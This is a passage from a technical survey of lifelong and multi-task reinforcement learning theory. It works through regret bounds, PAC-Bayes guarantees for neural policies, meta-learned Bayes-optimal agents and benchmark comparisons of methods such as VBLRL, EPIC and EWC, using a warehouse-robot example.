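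For the extended algorithm, the limit on the experience needed is proportional to the number of state-action pairs whose upper limit on value is not clearly below the best value in that state. If old tasks rule out 300 of 400 pairs, the limit on experience falls to a quarter of RMax's, and if they rule out none, it is the same. Lecarpentier and colleagues prove that transfer can't make this limit worse, which is a weaker result than their conclusion that transfer can't do harm. A tighter upper limit on value also changes the order in which the agent explores, and this could make an individual run slower.

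The difficulty is that the robot can't measure D for an action it hasn't tried today. It has to assume the largest difference that any possible task could show, which is often too large to permit any transfer. An operator can supply a smaller maximum, or the agent can use the largest difference among its past tasks. But that is safe only if it has already met both members of the most different pair. When every task has a probability of at least p, the chance of having missed one of them after m tasks is at most

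2(1 − p)^m − (1 − 2p)^m

This drops below 5% after 17 tasks if p is 0.2, and after 366 tasks if p is 0.01. The formula requires tasks to be drawn at random from a finite set, so a robot that learns the maximum from experience needs an assumption much like Brunskill and Li's.

In experiments on an 11 by 11 grid, the method began to benefit from transfer on the second task, whereas MaxQInit, an earlier method with a similar guarantee, needed twelve tasks. However, Lecarpentier and colleagues counted an action as known after ten tries while setting the required accuracy to 0.01. If the agent slips 5% of the time, ten tries estimate that probability with a standard deviation of about 0.07, well above 0.01, so the experiments support the idea behind the method more than its guarantee.

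### The same physics with different goals

Suppose the warehouse's floor and loads never change, but the bay that earns points keeps changing, and the robot is told each time. *Provably Efficient Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Yang and Cheng, 2022) studies tasks like these, which share their physics and differ only in their rewards. The tasks may come in any order, and an opponent may even choose them in response to the agent's behaviour. The paper gives the example of a household robot that breaks a glass and then has to clean it up.

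They also assume a linear structure. The learner is given d features of each state and action, and the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of these features. The reward is a weighted sum of d′ other features, which also depend on the task.

Their simpler algorithm, Lifelong-LSVI, stores every transition it has seen. When a new task arrives, it attaches the new rewards to the old transitions and estimates values by regression, working backwards from the last step of an episode. It adds a bonus for actions whose features it has rarely seen. After K episodes of H steps, the total regret is, with high probability, at most

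√((d³ + dd′)H⁴K)

ignoring constants and logarithms. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, whatever the order of the tasks.

The proof relies on bonuses large enough that the agent overestimates values. Apart from chance variation, the agent therefore loses no more in an episode than a small multiple of the bonuses along its path. Each visit reduces the bonus for similar features, and features can vary in only d independent directions, so the bonuses cannot stay large for long.

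If an agent can earn at most one point per step, it can't lose more than 50 points in a 50-step episode. With d = d′ = 10, the bound on the average loss per episode falls below 50 points only after 2.75 million episodes, and it reaches 5 points only after 275 million.

Lifelong-LSVI also has to replan for every new task. The main algorithm, UCBlvd, learns one value function for all tasks and replans only when it has gathered enough new data. The number of plans is proportional to dH log(K), or roughly 7,000 for a million episodes in this example. The regret bound stays the same, but the theorem needs an additional assumption, similar to Bellman completeness. Amani and colleagues also assume unlimited memory. Their result doesn't apply to a waxed floor, because wax changes the physics.

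### Shared features that the agent must discover

An agent may have to find the useful features itself. Researchers often study this problem in linear bandits, which have no states or transitions. In each round the agent chooses a list of d numbers, a, and receives the reward a₁θ₁ + … + a_dθ_d plus noise. In an online shop, a might list 100 characteristics of a product and θ a customer's preferences for them. If two tastes explain all customers' preferences, every θ lies in the same two-dimensional subspace. LPG-FTW, the factored policy method described earlier, makes a similar assumption about policy weights.

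Earlier theorems for tasks in sequence relied on task diversity, the assumption that any long enough run of tasks varies along all the shared dimensions. If the first 2,500 customers differ in only one taste, the agent can't learn the other taste from them. *Beyond Task Diversity* (Duong, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives the first useful bound without this assumption.

Their algorithm, BOSS, keeps a weight for each of a large set of candidate subspaces. On a randomly chosen share of tasks, it explores all d directions, estimates θ and reduces the weight of every candidate that doesn't nearly contain the estimate. On the other tasks, it draws a candidate at random according to the weights and explores only that candidate's m directions, which is much quicker if the candidate is right. For N tasks of τ rounds each, the regret is at most

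Nm√τ + N^(2/3) τ^(2/3) d m^(1/3) + Nd² + τmd

ignoring constants and logarithms. Learning each task separately gives Nd√τ. The proof adds the cost of the exploratory tasks to the cost of tasks on which BOSS uses a wrong candidate. Exploring more often eliminates wrong candidates sooner, so the algorithm chooses the exploration rate that balances the two costs.

The table evaluates these formulas for 100 dimensions, two of which are shared. It includes a bound that Qin and colleagues proved in 2022 by assuming that tasks are diverse, and a lower bound that no learner can beat. The figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

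| | 1,000 tasks of 10,000 rounds | A million tasks of a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Learning each task separately | 10 million | 100 billion |
| BOSS | 18 million | 25 billion |
| Best earlier bound, with task diversity | 0.8 million | 2.2 billion |
| Lower bound for any learner | 0.6 million | 2.1 billion |
| Total number of rounds | 10 million | 1,000 billion |

In the smaller case, BOSS's bound is worse than the bound for learning separately, and both are vacuous, because even an agent that earns nothing loses at most 10 million points if the best action earns at most one point per round. More than half of BOSS's 18 million comes from the Nd² term, which adds 10,000 points per task, as many as the task has rounds. BOSS also has to explore all 100 directions on 54% of the tasks. In the larger case, it does so on only 2.5%, and its bound is about a quarter of the bound for separate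 learning.

Computation is an even greater obstacle. Duong and colleagues tested BOSS with 10 dimensions, three of them shared. The theory requires more than 10³¹ candidate subspaces for this case, but they used 100,000 random ones. BOSS still had less regret than both separate learning and their implementation of the 2022 method over 4,000 tasks, with the third shared dimension first appearing at task 3,501. Adding the true subspace to the candidates reduced regret further.

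For full reinforcement learning, recent results mostly assume that all the tasks are available at once. Lu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process*, allow the shared features to be non-linear, as in a neural network. For M bandit tasks of T rounds each, their regret bound is

√(MTE(Mk + log 𝒩))

Here k is the number of shared features, and log 𝒩 measures how many sets of features the agent must choose among. E is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each input can still provide new information. When agents learn each task separately, the regret bound for every task includes log 𝒩. When log 𝒩 is much larger than Mk, learning 100 tasks together reduces the bound on total regret about tenfold.

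The bound for their MDP version is looser if the features are slightly wrong. If I is the largest error that one step of look-ahead can introduce, the bound includes an extra loss of I√E per step, however long the agent learns. With I = 0.001 and E = 100, this adds 0.5 to the bound for every 50-step episode.

*Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026) assumes that tasks share the same physics and that their rewards depend on a few common features. The agent first explores without rewards, then builds a policy for collecting informative data, estimates the rewards of all tasks together and finally computes a policy for each task. The regret bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes, because the agent stops learning once it has estimated the rewards. Either result could apply to a fleet of robots working on different tasks, but not to a single robot that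 meets its tasks one after another.

### Safe policies with shrinking regret

These bounds limit the total reward an agent loses, but even a single mistake may be unacceptable. *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) requires every policy to satisfy safety constraints while the agent learns. As in LPG-FTW, each task's policy parameters are α = Ls, where L holds components shared across tasks and s holds the task's weights for combining them. The constraints are linear, Aα ≤ b. An engineer could use one to keep the parameter that converts distance into wheel power at or below 2.

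In each round, the agent updates L and the recipes without regard to safety, then moves to the closest solution that satisfies all the constraints. The theorem states that after R rounds, the total loss exceeds that of any fixed safe choice of L and recipes by an amount that grows no faster than √R. The proof uses a standard inequality from online learning:

regret ≤ ηRG² + W/η

Here η is the step size, G is the largest slope of the loss, and W measures how far the best solution is from the starting point. Setting η to 1/√R gives a regret bound of (G² + W)√R. If G² and W were both 1, the regret after 10,000 rounds would be at most 200, or 0.02 per round.

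But the proof's limits on G² and W both grow in proportion to the number of different tasks. If every round brings a new task, the bound grows like R√R, which is faster than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. The result suits a robot that keeps returning to a fixed set of tasks better than one that keeps meeting new ones.

The theorem also replaces the true loss with a linear approximation around the previous solution, and assumes that the agent sees the whole loss function after each round, whereas a real robot sees only the results of the actions it took. One condition requires the smallest eigenvalue of LLᵀ to be positive, which is possible only if there are at least as many shared ingredients as policy parameters, so that L doesn't compress anything. A later step of the derivation uses LᵀL instead, which avoids the problem.

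In simulations of a mass on a spring and a pole on a cart, the method learned faster than ordinary policy gradients and an earlier lifelong method. But its safety constraints apply only to the policy's parameters, so a cap on wheel power that prevents collisions on concrete may not prevent them on a waxed floor. Amani and colleagues bound the loss in actual return without a linear approximation, but their algorithms have no safety constraints.

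### Limits that apply to every learner

A weak bound may be the fault of the proof or the algorithm, whereas a lower bound holds for every possible learner. For the linear bandits above, the lower bound is

Nm√τ + d√(mτN)

Even a learner that knows the shared subspace has to estimate m numbers in each task, which accounts for the Nm√τ term. The rest comes from having to find the subspace. BOSS's bound is 28 times the lower bound in the table's smaller case and 12 times in the larger. Duong and colleagues speculate that some of this gap comes from not assuming that the tasks are diverse, but nobody has proved how much of it is unavoidable.

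It can also be hard to tell whether old features are adequate for a new task. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025) studies this problem in supervised learning. Its algorithm trains a small prediction layer on top of the old features and checks the error on a few examples. If the error is too high, the algorithm retrains the features on stored data from this task and from earlier tasks that failed the check.

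The check requires knowing how much error would remain even with perfect features. Otherwise, an error could come from noise or from a missing feature. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a linear problem with d dimensions, no test can tell the two apart with probability 2/3 from fewer than c√d examples, where c is a constant. This holds even when the missing feature causes a large error. With a million dimensions, the minimum is 1,000c examples, however few features the agent uses.

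A counting argument also gives a minimum for memory. Suppose an agent must be able to perform any of its old tasks again when given the task's label, and each state has one best action. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, so storing one takes 200 bits, and storing policies for a thousand unrelated tasks takes 200,000 bits. With less memory, two histories that require different actions on some old task would leave the agent with the same memory contents. It would then act the same way after both and get that task wrong after at least one of them.

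Shared structure lowers this minimum. If the thousand tasks come from only three MDPs, the agent needs 600 bits for three policies and about 1,600 more to record which label belongs to which policy. Wang and colleagues' algorithm also saves memory, because it stores data only from tasks that failed the check. However, they assume that a finished task never returns, so their result does not address forgetting.

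The counting argument does not give a lower bound on computation. BOSS considers an enormous number of candidate subspaces and Lifelong-LSVI replans constantly, but a better algorithm might avoid both.

### Which assumptions can data test?

Past data can contradict most of these assumptions but can't establish that they will continue to hold. If the robot measures a floor precisely and finds that it behaves halfway between two known kinds, the assumed gap between kinds is wrong. After 300 days without a new kind of floor, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that new kinds appear on fewer than 1% of days, but only if each day is an independent draw from the same distribution.

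The operator can test whether the physics has stayed the same by repeating an action and comparing the results with old records. The number of tries needed again depends on the size of the change. Detecting a change of ten percentage points in the success rate of a turn takes a few hundred tries, while detecting a change of one point takes tens of thousands.

Task diversity is harder to test. An agent can measure how widely its past tasks have varied, but only along the dimensions it has already discovered. The shop's first 2,500 customers would look diverse to an agent that didn't know about the second taste.

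Two of the conditions avoid this problem. The regret bound of Amani and colleagues holds for any order of tasks, so the order doesn't need to be tested. An engineer can check a constraint on policy parameters exactly before the robot moves, although testing whether that constraint prevents collisions still requires the right floor.

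## Can a neural policy carry a statistical guarantee?

Most of these theorems apply to agents with a table of states or a known list of features, and a neural network with a million weights has neither. Researchers have tried to get a guarantee for such networks in two ways. One is to prove a bound for a distribution over networks. The other is to train a network until it acts like a Bayesian agent, because existing theory already describes how such an agent behaves.

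### Bounds for a distribution over policies

The first route uses PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester introduced in 1999. Suppose the warehouse robot doesn't have one fixed set of weights but draws its weights each morning from a distribution P. Its loss for the day is the share of boxes it fails to deliver. Before training, an engineer chooses a prior distribution P₀. The robot then trains on n independent days and learns P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

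expected loss ≤ training loss + √([KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n)

The expected loss is the average loss over new days from the same distribution and over draws of the weights. The bound holds for every P at once, so the robot can choose P by any method after seeing the data.

The KL term loosens the bound to account for choosing a policy after seeing the training data. If the prior spreads its probability equally over 1,000 candidate policies and the robot settles on one of them, the KL divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. With that many candidates, one may have done well on the training days by luck. If the robot keeps P = P₀, it hasn't used the data to choose, and the KL divergence is zero.

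The proof has three steps:

1. For a single policy that someone chose in advance, the average loss over n independent days is close to the true average, and large gaps are exponentially rare.
2. The engineer also chose the prior in advance, so large gaps are still rare on average over all the policies that the prior can produce.
3. An inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan carries this result over to any other distribution. For any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ P₀) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P₀.

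With a training loss of 0.2, a KL divergence of 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the expected loss is 0.60 after 50 days and 0.27 after 2,000. But a network's KL divergence can easily exceed 10. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviations, the divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts in the means, measured in standard deviations. If training shifts each of a million means by a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 5,000. Even after 2,000 days, the bound then adds 1.12 to the training loss, which makes it vacuous. If each mean shifts by only a hundredth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 50 and the bound adds 0.12.

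Unlike the guarantees of hierarchical Bayesian models, this one holds even if the prior is wrong, though a poor prior makes the bound looser.

### EPIC and its world policy

Zhang and colleagues apply this theory to a stream of tasks. Their algorithm, EPIC (Empirical PAC-Bayes that Improves Continuously), learns a distribution over policy weights, the "world policy", which should be a good starting point for any task in the stream. In the Gaussian version that they run, EPICG, each weight has a mean and a standard deviation. The algorithm works in blocks of N tasks:

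1. The agent stores each new task until it has N of them.
2. It draws several sets of weights from the world policy and runs each set on all N tasks, for H steps per task.
3. It adjusts the means and standard deviations by gradient descent, to reduce the average loss on these tasks plus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the prior.
4. It moves the prior a fraction λ of the way towards the new world policy.
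5. It multiplies λ by a decay factor α, empties its memory and starts the next block.

In the experiments, λ starts at 0.9 and α is 0.95. If the prior mean of a weight is 0 and the world policy has moved the weight to 1, the first update moves the prior mean to 0.9. By the 80th update, λ has shrunk to about 0.016, so the prior mean moves only about 1.6% of the way to the world policy's value.

The prior changes during learning because a good one is hard to choose at the start. With a fixed prior, the penalty would also grow as learning moved the world policy away from its starting point.

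For a network with a million weights, EPICG stores four million numbers for the world policy and the prior, plus the data from the current block. It needs a signal when a task ends but doesn't need task labels. Step 2 is easy in a simulator, which can recreate all N tasks. A real robot can't recreate earlier conditions, such as last week's wax, so it would have to test the sampled weights on the day of each task.

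### The theorem with numbers in it

EPIC's main theorem assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes that each new set of weights depends on earlier sets only through the most recent one. After K tasks, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−K^g), the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most the sum of two terms:

first term = (2H√N/√K) × (λr/(1 − α)) × √((1 − α^(2K/N − 2)) / (s(1 − α²)))

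second term = 2H√N / K^((1 − g)/2)

The loss here is the negative of the total reward. The largest total variation distance between one world policy and the next is r, and the smallest non-zero probability that any of the policy distributions gives to any event is s. The exponent g, between 0 and 1, sets the trade-off between confidence and tightness. Zhang and colleagues use 1/4 as their example.

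They do not put numbers into the formula, so the figures that follow are separate calculations and not results from their paper. Take 2,000 tasks, the number in many of their experiments, with N = 25 and 200 steps per episode. The total reward then lies between 0 and 200, and the second term alone is

2 × 200 × 5 / 2,000^0.375 ≈ 116

An agent that averaged 180 in training would have a guaranteed average of 64 before the first term is subtracted. Reducing the second term to 20 takes about 215,000 tasks.

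The bound is loose partly because its confidence level is high, at 99.75% for 2,000 tasks. Choosing g to give 95% instead lowers the second term to 86. Discounting would make the bound less informative. With a discount factor of 0.99, no agent could collect more than about 87 points in 200 steps, so a term of 116 would be enough to make the bound vacuous.

With the published values of λ and α, the first term is roughly 2,600 × r/√s. If the agent chose among only 100 candidate policies, all with non-zero probability, s would be at most 0.01 and the first term would be at least 26,000 × r. To keep that term below the remaining 64 points, each update could shift at most about 0.25% of the probability between policies, so the agent would hardly adapt.

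The "expected loss" on the left side of the theorem is an average over the K tasks that the agent has already met, each with the world policy in use at the time, so the theorem does not directly limit the loss on task 2,001. If the tasks were independent draws from one distribution, a similar argument would give a limit for a new task, but only for a world policy picked at random from all 80 blocks, not specifically the latest one. That limit would also not apply to EPICG-SAC, a variant that fine-tunes the sampled weights on each new task with the standard algorithm SAC, because the theorem is about the weights as drawn.

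### Why the Gaussian version falls outside the theorem

The first term has s in its denominator, so the theorem requires a smallest non-zero probability. A continuous distribution has no such minimum, because any interval of weight values with positive probability contains a shorter one with half that probability. For Gaussian weights, s is therefore zero and the first term is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee for EPICG, the version used in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues do not raise this point, which follows from comparing their assumption with their algorithm.

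Treating the weights as the rounded numbers that a computer stores doesn't make the bound useful. Just 20 weights with two possible values each would have about a million combinations, and s could be at most one in a million. The first term would be 2.6 million × r.

The proof needs s only because it replaces the KL divergence with a simpler distance. An earlier line keeps the divergence and could cover Gaussians if each prior is independent of the tasks used to score the policy. With 80 blocks, 200 steps and 95% confidence, this version keeps the gap below 200 points only if the divergences add up to less than about 33, or 0.4 per update. A policy with a million weights could then move each weight, on average, less than a thousandth of a standard deviation from the prior.

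The algorithm and the proof also update the prior differently. In the algorithm, the new prior is λ parts world policy and 1 − λ parts old prior, while the proof swaps these weights. As λ decays, the prior in the proof moves almost all the way to the world policy at each update, so the divergences shrink quickly. The prior in the algorithm moves less and less, so the proof does not rule out its divergence staying large.

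The assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 causes a smaller problem. In one test, an ant-like robot has to walk forwards or backwards. Its final reward was negative with every value of λ, so the rewards can't all have been in that range unless Zhang and colleagues rescaled them for training. Rescaling would make the theorem apply, but the guaranteed score would have to be converted back to the original scale.

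Another theorem shows that the agent needs at least (16NH²/ε²)^(1/(1 − g)) tasks to get within an amount proportional to ε of the best possible world policy. With ε = 20 this is about 1.4 million, and other terms add to it. The proof relies on earlier work on policy gradients for the convergence of gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their objective is non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a solution far from the best.

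### The bound as a training objective

Zhang and colleagues' practical case for the bound does not depend on how tight it is. A bound can be far too loose to certify anything and still guide learning usefully, because adding a constant to an objective does not change where its minimum lies. Their penalty discourages the world policy from fitting the latest 25 tasks too closely. When they removed it, the agent adapted more slowly, reached lower rewards and varied more between runs. This is good evidence for a penalty on the KL divergence, but not for the particular constants in the theorem.

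They also use the bound to guide the choice of memory size. A larger N means fewer updates, which reduces one factor in the first term, but it also increases √N, which multiplies both terms. They conclude that an intermediate N is best, and report that experiments confirm this. They tried 5, 10, 25 and 50, and chose 25 in ten of their 14 environments and 10 in the other four.

A trade-off is plausible, because a block of five tasks gives a noisy picture of the stream and a block of 50 delays learning. But the formula doesn't show which block size is best. For 2,000 tasks, the second term is 52 with N = 5, 116 with N = 25 and 164 with N = 50. With the published λ and α, the first term also rises over this range unless a larger N makes r much smaller. An operator who minimised the bound would therefore choose N = 5, which was never the best value in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues recommend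 starting at N = 25 and tuning it.

### Tighter certificates

More recently, *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that accounts for the dependence between a robot's successive observations. The bound includes the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the robot's starting state to stop affecting its current one. If the robot's position 100 steps ago doesn't help predict its position now, 10,000 steps provide about as much information as 100 independent observations. The paper reports bounds tight enough to be informative for SAC on several continuous control tasks, and introduces PB-SAC, an algorithm that uses the bound during training to guide exploration.

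This suggests that neural networks are not in themselves the obstacle. But the result only deals with dependence between the steps of an agent's experience, and a stream of changing tasks adds the problem of not knowing what the next task will be. Any bound of this kind also relies on a value for the mixing time, which measures how quickly the influence of past states fades. If a robot can roll off a ramp and never get up again, that influence does not fade.

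If a policy has stopped learning, the operator can instead freeze it and test it on fresh tasks from the same distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average total reward over 2,000 fresh tasks is within about 6 points of the true average with 95% confidence, on the same scale of 0 to 200. For a margin of 20 points, 185 tasks are enough, or about 1,100 at the near-certainty that EPIC's theorem provides after 215,000 tasks. The test makes no assumption about the network and requires no prior. However, the agent can't train on the test tasks, and the guarantee no longer applies once the weights change.

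### Networks that learn to act like Bayesian agents

The second route, memory-based meta-learning, avoids this last problem by letting an agent learn without changing its weights. Researchers train a recurrent network, whose memory state changes with each observation, on a very large number of short episodes, each with a new task drawn from some distribution. They then freeze the weights, so the network can adapt to another task only through its memory.

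Such training pushes the network towards Bayes' rule. Suppose each episode is one day in the warehouse, with the chance of a successful tight turn drawn from Beta(18, 2). The network has to state the probability that the next turn will succeed, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. After three successes in five turns, answering 0.84 minimises its average error. This is the Bayesian estimate calculated earlier, although nobody gave the network a prior or a formula.

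The argument also applies to actions. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises the expected return averaged over the prior, and meta-training maximises the same average over the training tasks. A network that reaches this maximum is therefore Bayes-optimal for the distribution it trained on. It also explores the right amount, because the return includes the rewards that exploration leads to later in the episode.

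Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether trained networks behave Bayes-optimally in practice. They used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks with two actions each, all simple enough that they could calculate the optimal solution. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agents. The ten training runs on each task differed at first but converged on the same behaviour.

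They also compared the agents' internal computations by training a small network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's, then checking whether the translated states led to the same outputs. If this works in both directions, the two agents perform equivalent computations. The Bayes-optimal agents could simulate the trained networks well, but the networks could not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agents accurately.

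Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. A Bayesian agent predicting coin flips stores only the number of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. A network may store the two sequences differently, in which case its state can't be recovered from the counts alone. This doesn't harm prediction, but it makes the network's memory harder to interpret.

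In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that translated well into Bayesian ones. A large random network retains traces of its whole input history, and a flexible translator can compute the counts from those traces. Decoding a Bayesian belief from a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that belief.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The argument for Bayes-optimality requires training to succeed completely. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeats the simulation test on six classes of task, some much harder. It compares an ordinary recurrent agent, which learns from rewards alone, with one whose memory learns only by predicting the next observation and reward. The ordinary agent's return was close to optimal in most tasks, but its memory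 states matched the Bayesian ones less closely than the predictive agent's did.

In two cases the ordinary agent's behaviour was also suboptimal. One was a bandit with eleven actions. Among the first ten, one action gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but the size of its reward identifies the best action. A reward of 0.3, for instance, means the third action is best. The ordinary agent learned to try the eleventh action first, but then did not use the information consistently. The predictive agent learned the optimal policy.

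The other was the hardest version of the Tiger problem. The agent faces two doors. Behind one is a treasure worth 10 points, and behind the other is a tiger that loses the agent 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, but what it hears is sometimes wrong, and in this version the tiger also moves. Only the predictive agent came close to the optimal return.

Kuo and colleagues tested both agents outside the training distribution, on an easier setting of the moving-tiger problem. They trained the agents with sounds that were right 70% of the time, then tested them without further training on sounds that were right 80% of the time. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94, near the optimum, while the ordinary agent's was −25.56.

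The simpler case of a tiger that stays put shows why such a change matters. After two matching sounds, an agent that assumes each sound is 70% accurate is 84% sure of the tiger's location and expects to lose 7 points by opening the other door. If it assumed 80% accuracy, it would be 94% sure and expect to gain 3.5 points. An agent that is Bayes-optimal at 70% accuracy would therefore listen longer than it should at 80%. Optimality on the training tasks does not ensure good behaviour on changed ones, so the predictive agent's success in this test is an experimental result that does not follow from the theory.

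A life longer than the training episodes is another kind of change. Mikulik and colleagues found that networks trained on 20 steps still behaved well when they ran for 30. In *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, De Vries, He and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to predict curves from up to 50 points. The prediction error fell as the networks saw more points, up to 50, and then rose slightly.

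De Vries and colleagues also estimated recurrent agents' uncertainty by fitting a Gaussian around the memory state with the Laplace approximation. A proper posterior narrows with more data and gradually stops moving. In a bandit and a small grid world, an ordinary agent's estimated posterior kept narrowing, but the divergence from one step to the next grew. De Vries and colleagues conclude that such agents are overconfident and never settle on a stable estimate. The narrowing is partly built into their calculation, which adds up precision at every step, so the continued movement of the memory state is stronger evidence of a problem. This matters for lifelong use because an agent that earns good returns over 50 steps may have a memory that drifts over 50,000.

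A Bayes-optimal agent may still not behave as its operator wants. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents are neutral towards risk and ambiguity. They consider only the expected return, and they act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the uncertainty exactly. On the last trip of the day, a Bayes-optimal robot would be indifferent between a route that had succeeded on half of 1,000 trips and one it had never tried, if its prior gave the new route an even chance of success. Changing the meta-training procedure made agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity in simple decision experiments.

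### What the operator can still guarantee

A meta-trained network's prior is implicit in the choice of training tasks. If the warehouse robot trained on days drawn from Beta(18, 2), a day that starts with two successes in ten turns would have appeared about once in 13,000 episodes, so errors on such days would hardly affect the average that training optimises. On a badly polished floor, a true Bayesian agent with this prior would adapt slowly, but an engineer could calculate how slowly. The network might adapt faster or slower than that, and the engineer could find out only by testing it.

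A modest guarantee still holds when the distribution of tasks changes. Because the weights are frozen, the operator can test the network on fresh tasks as before, even though it learns during each one. If the task distribution then shifts by a total variation distance of ε, the average return changes by at most ε times the range of possible returns. For example, if returns span 200 points and a new kind of floor appears on one day in twenty, the average return falls by at most 10 points per day. Someone still has to supply ε, and on days with the new floor the return could fall by the full 200 points.

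This works as long as the robot clears its memory each morning. If its memory carries over, the days are no longer independent tests, because a mistake on Monday can affect Friday. Each independent test must then cover a robot's whole lifetime, so the guarantee requires 185 lifetimes instead of 185 fresh tasks. Only a simulator or a very large fleet could provide that many.

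## How do the two approaches compare on the same tasks?

A statistical method can be worth using even if nobody can prove a useful bound for it. For example, a good prior might let the warehouse robot learn a new load from fewer deliveries. To test this idea, three groups compared their own statistically motivated methods with neural ones such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and each reported that its own method did best overall. Their methods also contain neural networks, so these experiments compare networks with and without a statistical model of the tasks.

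### VBLRL with little experience per task

Fu and colleagues tested VBLRL, which plans with Bayesian neural networks, on a simulated cheetah, one-legged hopper and two-legged walker. Each new task either set gravity to a random value between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, or rescaled the size and mass of four body parts by random factors in the same range. The cheetah had 40 tasks with 10,000 steps of experience per task, and the other two robots each had 20 tasks with 40,000 steps per task. The hopper and walker therefore each had 800,000 steps in total, fewer than *Continual World* allows for a single task.

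EWC and LPG-FTW, the factored policy method, received twice as much data because they learn without a model of the world. T-HiP-MDP, a hidden-parameter method, used one Bayesian network for all tasks. Another agent used the same network design and planner as VBLRL but started every task from scratch. The table gives the return at the end of training on each task, averaged over three runs.

| Robot and change | VBLRL | T-HiP-MDP | LPG-FTW | EWC | From scratch |
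|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, gravity | 227 | 170 | −29 | −3,441 | −40 |
| Cheetah, body parts | 174 | 87 | −218 | −5,455 | −59 |
| Hopper, gravity | 333 | 286 | 352 | 345 | 20 |
| Hopper, body parts | 296 | 228 | 286 | 139 | 21 |
| Walker, gravity | 334 | 269 | 166 | 182 | 210 |
| Walker, body parts | 311 | 267 | 166 | 207 | 196 |

VBLRL clearly beat EWC and LPG-FTW on the cheetah and the walker. On the hopper, the differences between VBLRL and LPG-FTW were smaller than the variation between runs. EWC's scores on the cheetah were about as bad at the start of each task as at the end, so it seems never to have learned to run.

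The best evidence of data efficiency comes from comparing VBLRL with the agent that started from scratch. In all six families, VBLRL scored higher near the start of a new task than the other agent did at the end. On the walker with changed gravity, for example, VBLRL started at 249 and the other agent finished at 210. The starting scores somewhat overstate VBLRL's early performance, because Fu and colleagues left out the first few rounds on each task, before the task's own model had begun to train. Still, the two agents shared a network design and a planner, so the gap must come largely from experience with earlier tasks.

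When VBLRL went back to old tasks, its average return was 5 to 31 points higher than just after training on them. The gain was often no larger than the variation between runs, but it was positive in all six families. LPG-FTW also retained its skills, losing at most 5 points, while EWC got worse in five families. VBLRL's advantage over LPG-FTW therefore comes much more from how well it learned the tasks than from how well it remembered them.

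That advantage may come from planning with a learned model rather than from Bayesian statistics. VBLRL plans this way, while EWC and LPG-FTW adjust a policy directly, which usually takes more data. Fu and colleagues concede that a lifelong method without a model could still perform better in practice if it learned single tasks much better. The two competitors that share VBLRL's planner also use Bayesian networks, so the table includes no ordinary network tested under the same conditions. The paper's separate tests of ordinary networks, described earlier, gave mixed results, and the shared world model was Bayesian in all of them.

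VBLRL also trains its world model on stored data from every earlier task, which EWC and LPG-FTW do not have. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say that storage limits or privacy rules can make this approach infeasible. They report that a world model trained on tasks in sequence without old data forgets what it learned, so VBLRL's good memory may depend as much on its stored data as on its posterior. To reduce forgetting without stored data, their method, DRAGO, trains a second network to generate states and actions like those of earlier tasks. A frozen copy of the old world model predicts the outcomes, and the new model trains on these predictions together with current data.

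Fu and colleagues also tested VBLRL on a simulated robot arm, but report these results only as graphs. VBLRL did best when the arm had to reach different hidden goals. On ten kinds of task, such as pushing an object or closing a drawer, it did about as well as LPG-FTW, and on fifty kinds it did much better. Fu and colleagues note that these last two sequences do not fit the usual hidden-parameter model, so the results suggest that VBLRL can work when tasks depart somewhat from its assumptions, though the agent was still told when each task began.

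### EPIC over thousands of tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested EPICG, the Gaussian version of EPIC, on the same six families, but with 1,000 or 2,000 tasks in each. They compared it with Continual-Dreamer, VBLRL, LPG-FTW, EWC, T-HiP-MDP and learning from scratch. They report a noticeable advantage for EPICG in most cases, but show the comparison only as curves.

The only scores printed in the EPICG paper come from a test of λ, the setting that controls how fast the prior moves. With λ at 0.9, EPICG's final reward was 192 on the cheetah with changed body parts, 345 on the hopper with changed body parts and 341 on the walker with changed gravity. VBLRL's scores in the table above are 174, 296 and 334, after far fewer tasks. The two papers may have used different episode lengths, so the scores are not properly comparable, but they show no sign of a large gap.

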